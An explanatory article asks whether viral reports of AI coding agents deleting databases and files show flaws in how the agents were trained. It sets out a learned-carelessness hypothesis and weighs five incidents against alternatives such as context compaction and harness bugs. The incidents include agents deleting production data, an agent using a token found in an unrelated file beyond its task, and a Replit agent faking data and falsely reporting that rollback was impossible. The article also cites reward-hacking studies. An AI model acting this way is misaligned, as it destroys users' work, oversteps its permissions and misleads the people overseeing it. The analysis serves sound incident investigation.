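# What viral reports of AI agents destroying data can show about how the agents were trained

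## What does it mean to say that training caused an agent to destroy data?

Since 2025, users have published accounts of AI agents that, during ordinary tasks, deleted databases, disks or folders of work the users wanted to keep. The best-known accounts concern PocketOS, a software company, and Replit, a platform for building software. Readers often take such accounts as evidence about how AI companies train their agents. Whether they are right depends partly on what "agent" and "training" mean, and people use both words loosely.

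### The parts of an agent

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools. The model only takes in and produces text. When its output contains a command, a separate program called the harness passes the command to the computer, collects the result and adds it to the model's next input. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or a person stops the loop.

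| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns input text into output text, using a fixed set of trained weights | The developer that trained it |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions, which the harness places before the user's request | The company that offers the agent |
| Harness | Builds the model's input, passes on its commands, enforces limits | The company that offers the agent, which may not be the model's developer |
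| Tools | Let the agent act: a command line, a file editor, a browser, outside services | The company supplies some, the user connects others |
| Credentials | Passwords and access keys that open accounts and databases | The user or the user's employer |
| Permission settings | Decide, together with the credentials, what the agent can do and which actions need a person's approval | The company sets defaults, which users and administrators can change |

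Coding agents, the kind in most of the deletion stories, work directly on files on the user's machine, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes, so what they can delete depends heavily on their settings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its coding agent Codex by default runs commands on a local computer inside a sandbox, where it has no network access and can edit only the current project's files. But users can approve running a command outside the sandbox, and they can loosen the default restrictions.

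In July 2026 OpenAI looked into reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files through Codex. OpenAI employee Thibault Sottiaux said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that this happened most often with full access on and the sandbox off. The model had tried to create a temporary directory by redefining $HOME, which holds the location of a user's personal folder, and had then deleted the personal folder by mistake. OpenAI then revised its documentation, steered users towards safer permission modes and added safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The model made the mistake, but a setting outside the model determined how much damage that mistake could do.

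### How developers train agents

Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing and code. In fine-tuning on examples, the developer adjusts the model to imitate good responses to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks without examples to copy, software scores each attempt, and the developer's algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely next time.

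An agent's training tasks come with a training environment, which consists of simulated files, tools and sometimes users, along with the rules for scoring. OpenAI trained an earlier Codex model on real-world coding tasks in a variety of such environments, partly so that it would keep running tests until they passed (*Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, 2025). One collection in Hugging Face's public catalogue, *Environments*, holds 1,000 synthetic tool-use environments with 10,000 tasks in total. Agents can also be trained in the harnesses that people use for everyday work. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes training a model separately inside three of them, Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands.

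For each attempt, the training software builds a fresh copy of the environment. The model works in it, a checker runs the tests and records a score, and the software discards the copy. Beam, which sells sandboxes for this purpose, explains that scores are comparable only if every attempt starts from the same state. It also lists deleted directories among the ordinary output of a half-trained model. Resetting is so standard that the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, describes a reset function that returns the starting state of each training attempt.

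### The learned-carelessness hypothesis

From these facts one can build an explanation of the deletions:

1. During reinforcement learning, agents practise in sandboxes that the training software resets after each attempt.
2. The score depends on whether the agent finished the task.
3. Deleting something that the tests do not check therefore costs nothing, and now and then it clears an obstacle.
4. The model acquires a readiness to delete, and this habit carries over to real systems, where nothing resets.

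No named researcher or company appears to have proposed the whole chain, so it is best treated as an inference from how developers train agents. The closest written version is *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post that the discussion forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against machine-written work. The post argues that training attempts end when the task ends, so the model never encounters the investigation, lost access or outside harm that would follow a bad action. Its cases are break-ins during cybersecurity tests, and it concedes that they do not establish the cause.

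*We need to RL less*, another LessWrong post, instead blames too much training pressure, with developers training models on tasks at the edge of their ability until the models put finishing the task above whatever else they had learned to respect. If that is right, adding realistic consequences to the sandbox might not be enough.

Sandboxing is standard advice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, treats it as a firm rule that an agent whose actions have lasting effects must train on a copy or mock-up of the live system. But *The Missing Half* (2026) reports that developers only sometimes use sandboxes in reinforcement learning on code, and that several open-source training projects have none. This does not weaken the hypothesis much, because losing a folder on an unprotected training machine hurts the machine's owner but lowers the agent's score only if the tests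 needed that folder.

It is easier to accept that the score depends on finished tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes rewards as a measure of task success and warns that training can reinforce unwanted ways of earning them.

At least two recent models were trained in part to avoid destroying data, so the premise that destruction has no effect on reward is false for that part of their training. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits in the middle of a task. It therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during GPT-5.3-Codex's reinforcement learning, and it rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes training GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without relying on extra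 instructions to be cautious. In both cases the training concerned a user's changes inside a workspace, and it is unclear how far the models' care extends to other places, such as a home directory.

The hypothesis also has a gap, because training that doesn't penalize an action doesn't necessarily reinforce it. GRPO, a common training method, runs the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose four of eight attempts pass the tests and score 1, while the other four fail and score 0. The average is 0.5, so training makes every choice in a passing attempt more likely, with a weight of +0.5, and every choice in a failing attempt less likely, with a weight of −0.5. GRPO usually rescales these weights too, without changing their signs. If two passing and two failing attempts deleted a folder, the weights on deletion cancel: 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If three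 passing attempts and one failing attempt did so, the sum is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1, and deletion becomes more likely. The hypothesis therefore requires either that deletion helps agents finish tasks, perhaps because wiping a broken build is quicker than repairing it, or that reinforcement learning weakens caution the model learned earlier.

The least certain step is probably whether habits from training carry over to real systems. In discussing cheating on tests, *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* says that a habit from one environment might spread "more or less" to others, depending on the model. OpenAI suggests in its GPT-5.6 document that careless behaviour may instead come from a model's mistaken belief that it is in a toy environment. An agent that knowingly deletes real data has a worse problem than one that is careful with real data but sometimes fails to recognise it, but a report of a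 lost database can look the same in both cases.

If the hypothesis is true, a model that has been through reinforcement learning should choose destructive commands more often than a copy saved before that training, given the same harness, instructions and task. The difference should shrink if the developer repeats the training with a penalty for destruction. If either prediction failed, that would count heavily against the hypothesis.

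### Three claims that reports run together

Someone who says that training made an agent delete a database is making three claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

- The agent issued the command.
- The model was disposed to issue it.
- A particular part of training produced that disposition.

A log that ties the destructive command to the agent's session can show that the agent issued it. Without such a log, it remains possible that a script or a colleague using the same credentials did.

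A model's disposition to destroy data depends on how often it does so, which a single incident can't show. The same alarming screenshot could come from a model that deletes the wrong folder once in a hundred thousand sessions or once in fifty. Measuring the rate requires putting the model in the same situation many times, preferably alongside another model for comparison. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It took the openings of internal coding sessions, had both models continue from the same points, and used an automatic monitor to grade the results. Sol more often did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, although OpenAI calls the absolute rates low.

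That is decent evidence of a difference in disposition, but it is not a deletion rate. The graded category includes deleting cloud data without approval, but also disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. A simulator supplied the tools' responses. In OpenAI's separate test of overwriting, Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it at finishing the task without any overwrites. OpenAI also found that system prompts stressing persistence can make the bad behaviour more pronounced, so a claim about a model's disposition has to specify the instructions the model was given.

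In one sense, every disposition of a model comes from training, since training set all its weights. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) relies on this. It compared several coding models using the same harness, tools and instructions, and attributed any remaining difference in behaviour to how the models were trained. But training includes the pretraining text, the examples, the practice tasks and the scoring, and the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. To show that disposable sandboxes in particular were to blame, one would need to compare versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained in such sandboxes.

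*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports roughly the right kind of experiment, but for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. Each of two models was given either ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks or a version that rewarded hacking, and was then tested on programming problems with tests that contradict the task. One model hacked 0.5% of the time after the ordinary training and 52% after the training that rewarded hacking. For the other model, the figures were 6.4% and 13%. Rewarding hacking made a large difference in one model and a smaller one in the other, while ordinary coding practice had little effect. Deletion might or might not follow the same pattern.

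A successful remedy doesn't identify the cause either. If rewarding GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving users' edits alone made it less destructive, then training can reduce the behaviour, but something else may have caused it. OpenAI also added instructions to the harness telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user, so any improvement in the product is harder to credit to training alone.

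Published reports seldom keep these claims apart. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. In one entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written rationale goes directly from a news article about deletions to a conclusion of "malfunction and misalignment". Such an article can support the claims that files disappeared and that the agent deleted them. But misalignment is a claim about the agent's disposition, and Sottiaux's account of missing sandboxes and a confused variable suggests that the causes were more mixed.

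### System, contextual and cognitive causes

Aircraft accident investigators expect a chain of causes, from an organisation's habits down to one person's slip. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts that approach. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups and lists the records that would help to identify those causes.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between uses. They include the training data, feedback and methods, but also the system prompt and the harness, so a fault in the system need not be a fault in training. Contextual factors are specific to each use, such as how the user worded the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could reach. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible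 flaws in behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do. These errors are the immediate cause of the harm, and they result from the other factors. The categories can overlap. For example, a scoring rule is part of the system, but it encodes a goal that comes from the task.

An invented case shows how the groups combine. A developer asks an agent to "clear out the old test data" before a demonstration. The system prompt tells the agent to finish its work without stopping for questions. The agent finds a database with "test" in its name, which the company has been using to run its shop since a hurried move the month before. In a settings file, it also finds a password that gives full rights over the database. The agent lists the contents, but the harness cuts long outputs short and omits that morning's customer orders. The agent then deletes the database.

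The vague request, the misleading name and the powerful password are contextual factors. The system prompt and the shortened output are system factors. The agent also made cognitive errors when it treated the database's name as proof of its contents and did not consider making a backup first. Training may be another system factor, if months of practice on databases that nobody needed made the agent less likely to consider a backup. But the instruction not to stop could have had the same effect on a model without that practice. A read-only password would have protected the orders regardless of how the model was trained.

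## What do the best-known reports record, and what do they leave out?

In the invented case, the reader knows what instructions the system prompt contained, what the password allowed and which lines the harness cut. People who report real deletions rarely know that much. They know what they saw on their screens and what was missing afterwards, and sometimes another company can supply some of the missing details. Five cases from July 2025 to September 2026 show how much the record can vary.

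### Two accounts that depend on the user's screen

Replit's users describe an application in ordinary language, and an agent builds it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it as he went. He was soon hooked, although three and a half days of work had added $607.70 to his $25 monthly plan. On 18 July he began to complain, first that the agent had been hiding bugs behind invented data and false reports, and then that it had deleted his production database, which held the live data. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

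Lemkin's proof consisted of screenshots of what The Register said "appear to be" messages from Replit. At first it was not clear who had emptied the database. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reproduces a message in which the agent reported an empty database and suggested that something had cleared it since Lemkin's last login. Lemkin seemed unsure too, as his first post on the subject began with "if". The claim that the agent was responsible seems to have rested on its later admission. Replit had not commented when The Register published, but WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. His statement is decent confirmation that the agent deleted the data, but it doesn't explain how that happened.

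The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July, he corrected his account of the loss, reporting that the rollback had worked.

The cause of the deletion is less clear. Hackaday identifies the destructive step as a "database push", a kind of command that developers normally use to change a database's structure. If so, the agent may have deleted the data as a side effect of an update rather than by choosing to delete it. Lemkin also criticized the product around the model, writing that Replit needed to separate its preview, staging and production versions cleanly. He added that apps of this kind have no way to enforce a code freeze, meaning an order to stop changing the code, so by his account the freeze was only text in the model's input.

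Anuraag Gupta's case, from the same month, is better documented because he worked in a terminal and kept the conversation. Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware who says he is not a developer, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there into another folder. The agent issued one command to create the new folder and another to move the files. Gupta then found that the old folder was empty and the new one didn't exist. Fortunately, he had set up the original folder for experiments.

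Gupta filed a bug report and attached what he called the full conversation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. The news site Mashable contacted him through X, but the opening of its report, reposted as *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), presents the deletion only as a user's claim.

Gupta concluded that the command to create the folder had failed and the agent had treated it as a success. The agent's last message had already suggested this. He wrote that on Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead, so each file would have taken the same name and overwritten the one before it, leaving only one. He warned readers that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool worked and that an AI had helped him write the analysis.

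Readers of Hacker News, a technology forum, argued over this theory in a thread that the site frontpage copies. One wrote that the Windows command refuses to move several files to a single file name and stops with an error. Another wrote that it creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. A third pointed out that overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, and that the output in Gupta's record shows no such file. Others suspected the agent's sandbox, since the new folder was outside the directory where the agent had permission to work. The thread can't settle the matter because these readers contradict one another and none reports rerunning Gupta's session.

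Which explanation is right matters for the question of training. If the harness blocked the new folder but returned a result that looked like success, the model acted sensibly on bad information. If the error message was in the model's input and the model went ahead anyway, it made the sort of cognitive error that training could plausibly make more or less common.

### A user who traced his own part in the deletion

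Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data and machine-learning engineering. In early 2026 he lost the database behind its course platform, with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. He had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, together with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the resources it manages, and its "destroy" command removes everything on that list. Grigorev gave his fullest explanation of how the wrong list came to be in place in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*:

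1. On a new laptop, he began a second project and decided to share infrastructure with the first in order to save money. Claude Code advised him to create a separate Terraform project, and he overruled it.
2. His state file was still on the old computer. Terraform therefore behaved as if nothing existed yet and planned about a hundred new resources, where he expected five or six. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission checks, so it had started creating them before he had taken in the number.
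3. He stopped it. He then told it to delete only the new resources, to leave production alone and to show him a list first.
4. Meanwhile he brought over an archive containing the real state file. Claude Code unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's list now described the production system.
5. Claude Code suggested running "destroy" instead of removing the leftovers one at a time. He agreed, unaware that the list had changed.

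Amazon's cloud service deleted the nightly backups along with the database. Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. Amazon confirmed that it still held a copy and made it available to him about a day later, and he then restored everything.

Grigorev's account is more credible than most because he includes details that don't flatter him, such as the fact that he ignored the agent's advice. That advice is also some evidence against the idea that training had made the agent indifferent to consequences. But Claude Code had unpacked the archive itself, so the information that the state file had changed was probably in the model's input when it proposed to destroy everything. Grigorev had also already told it to leave production alone. He says he doesn't think Claude is to blame, but an investigator could agree and still want to know why the model missed the change.

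Readers can't learn that from an interview with Grigorev. It gives the order of events as he remembers them, and he is also the source for Amazon's confirmation that it had kept a copy.

### A customer and a supplier who disagree

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings and customers. Its production database was deleted on Friday 24 April 2026, and the next day its founder, Crane, published a long account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane writes that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it found credentials that did not match. It then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the database.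 Crane prints the request, which names a storage volume, and reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete a volume. His newest recoverable backup was three months old. That Saturday, customers were arriving to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

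Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He prints the same request and confirms that Railway's API, which other programs use to send Railway instructions, carried it out. In the other four cases, no second party confirms the destructive command itself.

This confirmation may not be independent evidence that an agent sent the request. Abdelwahab explains that Railway handled the request exactly as it would have handled one from an ordinary script, and nothing in the printed command identifies the sender as an agent. Railway could confirm that the token was valid and the volume had been deleted. Crane was in a position to see that Cursor's agent had sent the request, and Abdelwahab may have relied on him for that part.

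The two men disagree about how much was lost. Crane wrote that the backups were deleted along with the volume, as Railway's documentation had led him to expect. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. He explains that Railway keeps emergency backups at another site, and that the outdated route the agent used had made the backups look unavailable. Crane accurately described what he could see, but his post is not a reliable record of how much data was lost in the end.

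Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right about the token. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that each amounted to full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that give access to only one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and says that this one had the widest scope available. But he admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Apart from a login system for outside applications, he describes no way to restrict a token to managing web addresses.

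They agree that someone who deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, while the same request through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to the API, so an agent that made the same mistake today should do much less harm.

Neither man explains where the agent got the volume's identifier, or whether anything in its input marked the volume as production. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the agent knowingly deleted live data or mistook it for a test copy. Crane describes the event as a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backup arrangements. He does not blame training, and he leaves the question of the model's responsibility for another article.

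### A post that its author can no longer be asked to defend

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports the figures and the developer's disbelief, but readers can no longer see what proof the developer offered in the post or whether other users challenged it.

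Deleting 48,218 files in 103 seconds works out to about 468 files a second, which suggests a single bulk command or script rather than thousands of separate choices. One wrong path in an otherwise sensible clean-up command could produce the same total. Similarly, the nine seconds reported at PocketOS measure how long the deletion took, not how much thought, if any, came before it.

### Which records are public

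The table grades what these accounts, and the material they point to, have made public. "Unclear" means that one cannot tell from the accounts whether a record is public, since somebody may have published it elsewhere. Gupta's transcript, for example, might show which model he was using.

| Incident | Full activity log | Exact model version | Harness version | Permission settings | Full instructions | Reasoning trace before the act | Independent confirmation |
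|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Partly public | Unclear | Unclear | Partly public | Partly public | Unclear | Partly public |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Partly public | Unclear | Unclear | Partly public | Partly public | Unclear | Unclear |
| Grigorev's course platform, early 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Public | Partly public | Unclear | Unclear |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Partly public | Partly public | Unclear | Partly public | Partly public | Unclear | Public |
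| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Some of these grades are generous. Grigorev's report is graded "public" for permission settings because he names both the mode that skipped approval and the shared state file through which the agent could reach production. The PocketOS report is graded "partly public" for the model version because Crane names Claude Opus 4.6, but a product name may not identify the exact weights. Its activity log is also graded "partly public" because the report includes one command and the agent's reply afterwards. Everything the agent did between starting the task and running that command is missing, including the search that found the token.

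A bug in the harness can contribute to an incident, though readers tend to ask only which model was involved. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor agent deleted files and terminated running processes after the user had told it not to run anything. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the part of the software that was supposed to restrain the agent. To rule out a similar bug in another incident, an investigator has to know which version of the harness was running.

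None of the five accounts includes the agent's reasoning trace from just before the destructive command, which is probably the most important omission. That text could show whether the agent mistook a production database for a test copy, or recognised the database and went ahead anyway. Lemkin, Gupta and Crane all published what their agents wrote after the damage was done.

### How retellings change the cause

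Most people learn of these incidents second-hand, and some errors in the retellings change who or what appears to be at fault. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic". In Crane's account, they are separate companies, with Cursor supplying the harness and Anthropic the model. Mallett later writes, more accurately, that Anthropic's model powers Cursor. But someone who reads only the opening will hold one company responsible for the system prompt, the limits on the agent and the training, and will have no reason to ask which of the three failed. Mallett also reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane's 30 hours were how long he had gone without hearing from Railway whether it could recover the data.

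Smith (2026) changes more of the story in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*. In his version, the agent finds an AWS key, uses it to delete the database, then looks for the backups and deletes those too. Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token and a single request, which also made the backups unavailable because of how Railway's system processed it. Smith turns one destructive act with a hidden side effect into two deliberate ones. A reader could reasonably suspect a determined agent, but the first-hand accounts give little reason to.

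Smith's article is based on an interview with the head of AppViewX, a company that sells software for controlling machine credentials, including AWS keys. The article then explains how that software would have flagged the AWS key. Smith writes that the interviewee chose this example partly because it is verifiable. It isn't clear whether the mistake began with Smith or his interviewee, but the altered story suits the product better than the real one.

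The rule that the agent broke also changes, more subtly, in the retelling. Mallett writes that the agent reportedly ignored a safeguard against destructive or irreversible actions. In Crane's post, the agent recites a rule against destructive *git* commands, git being a program that tracks changes to code. A request to delete a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not mention what the agent did. Crane drops the word "git" when he sums up the rule later in his post. He says that the agent's wording is consistent with Cursor's published prompt and his own project rules, but he does not print those in full, so they may contain a broader ban. The wording matters because a model that defies an explicit order has a different weakness from one that fails to extend an order to an obviously similar case, and a developer would probably train against them differently.

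Sometimes a report's false statement starts with the agent. Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback features and that Lemkin had lost everything, probably because the agent had wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

Retellings can also drop an eyewitness's doubts. WinBuzzer states Gupta's overwriting theory as fact, concludes that the other files were permanently deleted, and omits his warning that he knew little about the Windows tool. LatestLY calls him a software developer, which gives his diagnosis an authority he had disclaimed. A machine-written summary, the OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), merges the lost files with security flaws in the same program that could expose a user's data, and adds that Google issued urgent patches. A reader might well conclude that Google had fixed whatever emptied Gupta's folder, but the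 summary doesn't link any patch to his case.

Someone who was there can also describe the same incident in different ways. Grigorev wrote on X that Claude Code wiped the database, in a message reproduced in the blog post *Claude Code wiped entire production database*. In his newsletter, which dsr12 (2026) shared on a technology forum as *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, he wrote that he did it himself. Both statements are accurate, since the agent ran the command and Grigorev agreed to it. Fortune (2026) instead attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. That summary leaves out the most important step. The missing state file led only to unwanted new resources, and the production database was not in danger until the old state file arrived in the working folder.

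Even a direct quotation can be attached to the wrong event. Lemkin said he had told Replit eleven times, in capital letters, "not to do this". In The Register's article, the remark follows a sentence about a database of 4,000 invented people, so he may have meant the fake data and not the deletion. Anyone who cites the eleven warnings as proof that the agent knowingly deleted the database should check the recording first.

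### The fullest account and the thinnest

Of the five cases, PocketOS is the best documented, mainly because Crane and Railway published the same command despite their opposing interests. The September report about 48,218 files is the least documented. The two records differ most in how well they support the first claim in the opening section, that the agent issued the command.

For PocketOS that claim is very likely true. Crane describes an agent working in his staging environment, Railway confirms a deletion that used a token from his machine, and no other explanation has comparable evidence. Cursor's log of the session would remove most of the remaining doubt. For the September case, readers know that a developer posted the claim and that the developer or someone else later took the post down. People delete posts for many reasons, including embarrassment and unwanted attention, so the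 post's removal is weak evidence against the story. Still, the word "allegedly" in TechRadar's headline fits the evidence better than the article's opening, which presents it as fact that Claude Code did it.

Neither account shows how often the model would do such a thing, which the second claim requires. The PocketOS account is still useful because it describes a situation that a tester could build: a routine task, credentials that do not match, a token with excessive permissions in a nearby file and a volume whose importance is easy to miss. A researcher could run Claude Opus 4.6 through a harmless copy of that situation several hundred times, do the same with other models and count the deletions. Without the full instructions and the harness version, the copy would be approximate, and a low count might only mean that it lacked whatever led the agent to delete the data. Grigorev's account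 would support a similar test, with a state file that changes halfway through the task. A report that gave only a total number of files and a time in seconds would be almost no help in building such a test.

On the third claim, that a particular part of training produced the behaviour, even the fullest account provides little more evidence than the thinnest. An agent that goes looking for a token so that it can finish a task fits the learned-carelessness hypothesis. But the behaviour could also be explained by a system prompt that stresses persistence, or by a model that would have been careful if it had recognised the data as real. Evidence supports one explanation over others only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. To use invented figures, if a reader gives the hypothesis a one-in-three chance, and an incident like the one at PocketOS is 1.2 times as likely if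 the hypothesis is true as if it is false, the odds move from 1:2 to 1.2:2 and the probability rises from about 33% to 37.5%. A reader would need a much larger ratio to be convinced about training, and Crane's post contains nothing to justify one.

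## What else could have produced the same deletion?

A fault in the request, the tools, the harness or the way a company runs its product can lead a careful model to issue a command that looks reckless. Most of these faults would show up in some record, but rarely one the user can see.

### An instruction lost when the conversation was shortened

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session nears that limit, most harnesses have a model summarise the work so far, then replace the conversation with the summary. This is called compaction. If the user has asked the agent not to delete anything yet and the summary leaves that out, the model carries on without the instruction.

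Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, believes this happened to her in February 2026. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. Her screenshot shows the agent running more deletion commands after she had told it to stop. Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued. The harness may have held her messages back while the commands ran, or the model may have received them and kept deleting.

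Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated her situation in an experiment, described in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an inbox and an instruction similar to hers to an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The harness compacted each session once it passed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The researchers then sent a short message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted email in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

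Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). The weights were the same before and after compaction, so a difference in training can't explain why the deletions began only after it.

But in 47 of the 75 sessions without the instruction, the agent deleted nothing. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Besides leaving things out, the summaries may have changed the task. In one session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary replaced a request for suggestions with a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

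More capable models lose instructions too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used language models to find users' instructions in 44 real coding sessions and check whether they survived the next summary. The summaries dropped about 6% of the instructions that described a feature to build, but about 37% of those that put something off limits, which are also the most likely to protect a user's data. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover its goal from the files on disk, whereas a prohibition often exists only in the conversation.

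It is less clear how often a lost prohibition leads to a violation. In another test by Salle and colleagues, agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating. Agents broke a rule before the next summary in 23 of the 3,940 cases (0.6%) where a summary had dropped it, and in 3 of the 1,040 cases (0.3%) where the summary had kept it. With only three violations in the second group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Crane named in the PocketOS case, broke a rule in 12 runs, in 10 of them before any compaction.

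To find out whether an instruction was lost, an investigator needs the summary and the exact input the model received just before the destructive command. Even if the instruction was lost, training may be part of the explanation, because the model doing the task usually also writes the summary. In the cheating test, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules from each summary, while Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Some of that gap probably comes from how OpenAI and Anthropic trained the two models.

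### A fault in the harness

A harness can also remove part of the model's input by accident. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces users' complaints about worse work to three product changes, one of which had a bug that did this.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that later steps can build on it. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. But a bug made Claude Code keep clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent continued to issue commands with less and less record of why it had chosen the earlier ones, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

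Anthropic does not mention any deletions, but one could happen. Suppose an agent works out that an untidy folder holds the only copy of a customer's files. If the harness then discards that reasoning, the agent may treat the folder as clutter and delete it.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Two unrelated changes inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce, and the company needed more than a week to confirm the cause. A user with a few screenshots would have had very little chance of finding it.

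Even a developer's own investigation can be inconclusive. When users complained about Codex in 2025, OpenAI's Codex team reported that it had found no single large fault (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The team blamed a mixture of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, published later by a user, johnzfitch, gives a timeline of a harness fault that had been in released versions since 1 October 2025, a month before the team's findings. The user reported the fault, with a reproduction, in January 2026. This account is self-published, and it is unclear how many of the complaints the fault would explain.

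People also use the word "bug" loosely. In a short news summary, Renascence describes the GPT-5.6 deletions as a bug in Codex that OpenAI patched, while Sottiaux's statement attributes them to a mistake by the model. According to Renascence, Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it. That repair would be sensible whether the harness or the model was at fault, so it doesn't show which one was. To find out, one would need the harness's version, its release notes and the raw requests it sent to the model.

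### A tool that misled the agent

Agents rely on their tools for information about the outside world. If a command fails but the tool reports success, the agent chooses its next command based on a false belief, as may have happened when Gupta's new folder never appeared. A tool can also work as its maker intended and still surprise its user, as Railway's API did when it deleted volumes without the dashboard's delay.

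Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a production volume through the same API call. *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's forum, describes a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one of the volumes, but deleted the wrong one. They asked whether Railway could recover anything and later marked the thread as solved. Nobody replied in public, so readers can't tell whether the data was recovered.

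The customer did not say in the post whether an agent was involved. They wrote "I deleted", but Grigorev used similar words about a command that Claude Code ran. If antjanlaban sent the request by hand, a person made much the same mistake as the PocketOS agent, and reinforcement learning did not cause it. Deleting the wrong volume through an API and losing the data immediately would then be poor evidence of anything peculiar to agents. But we can't tell from one post whether people make this mistake as often as agents do.

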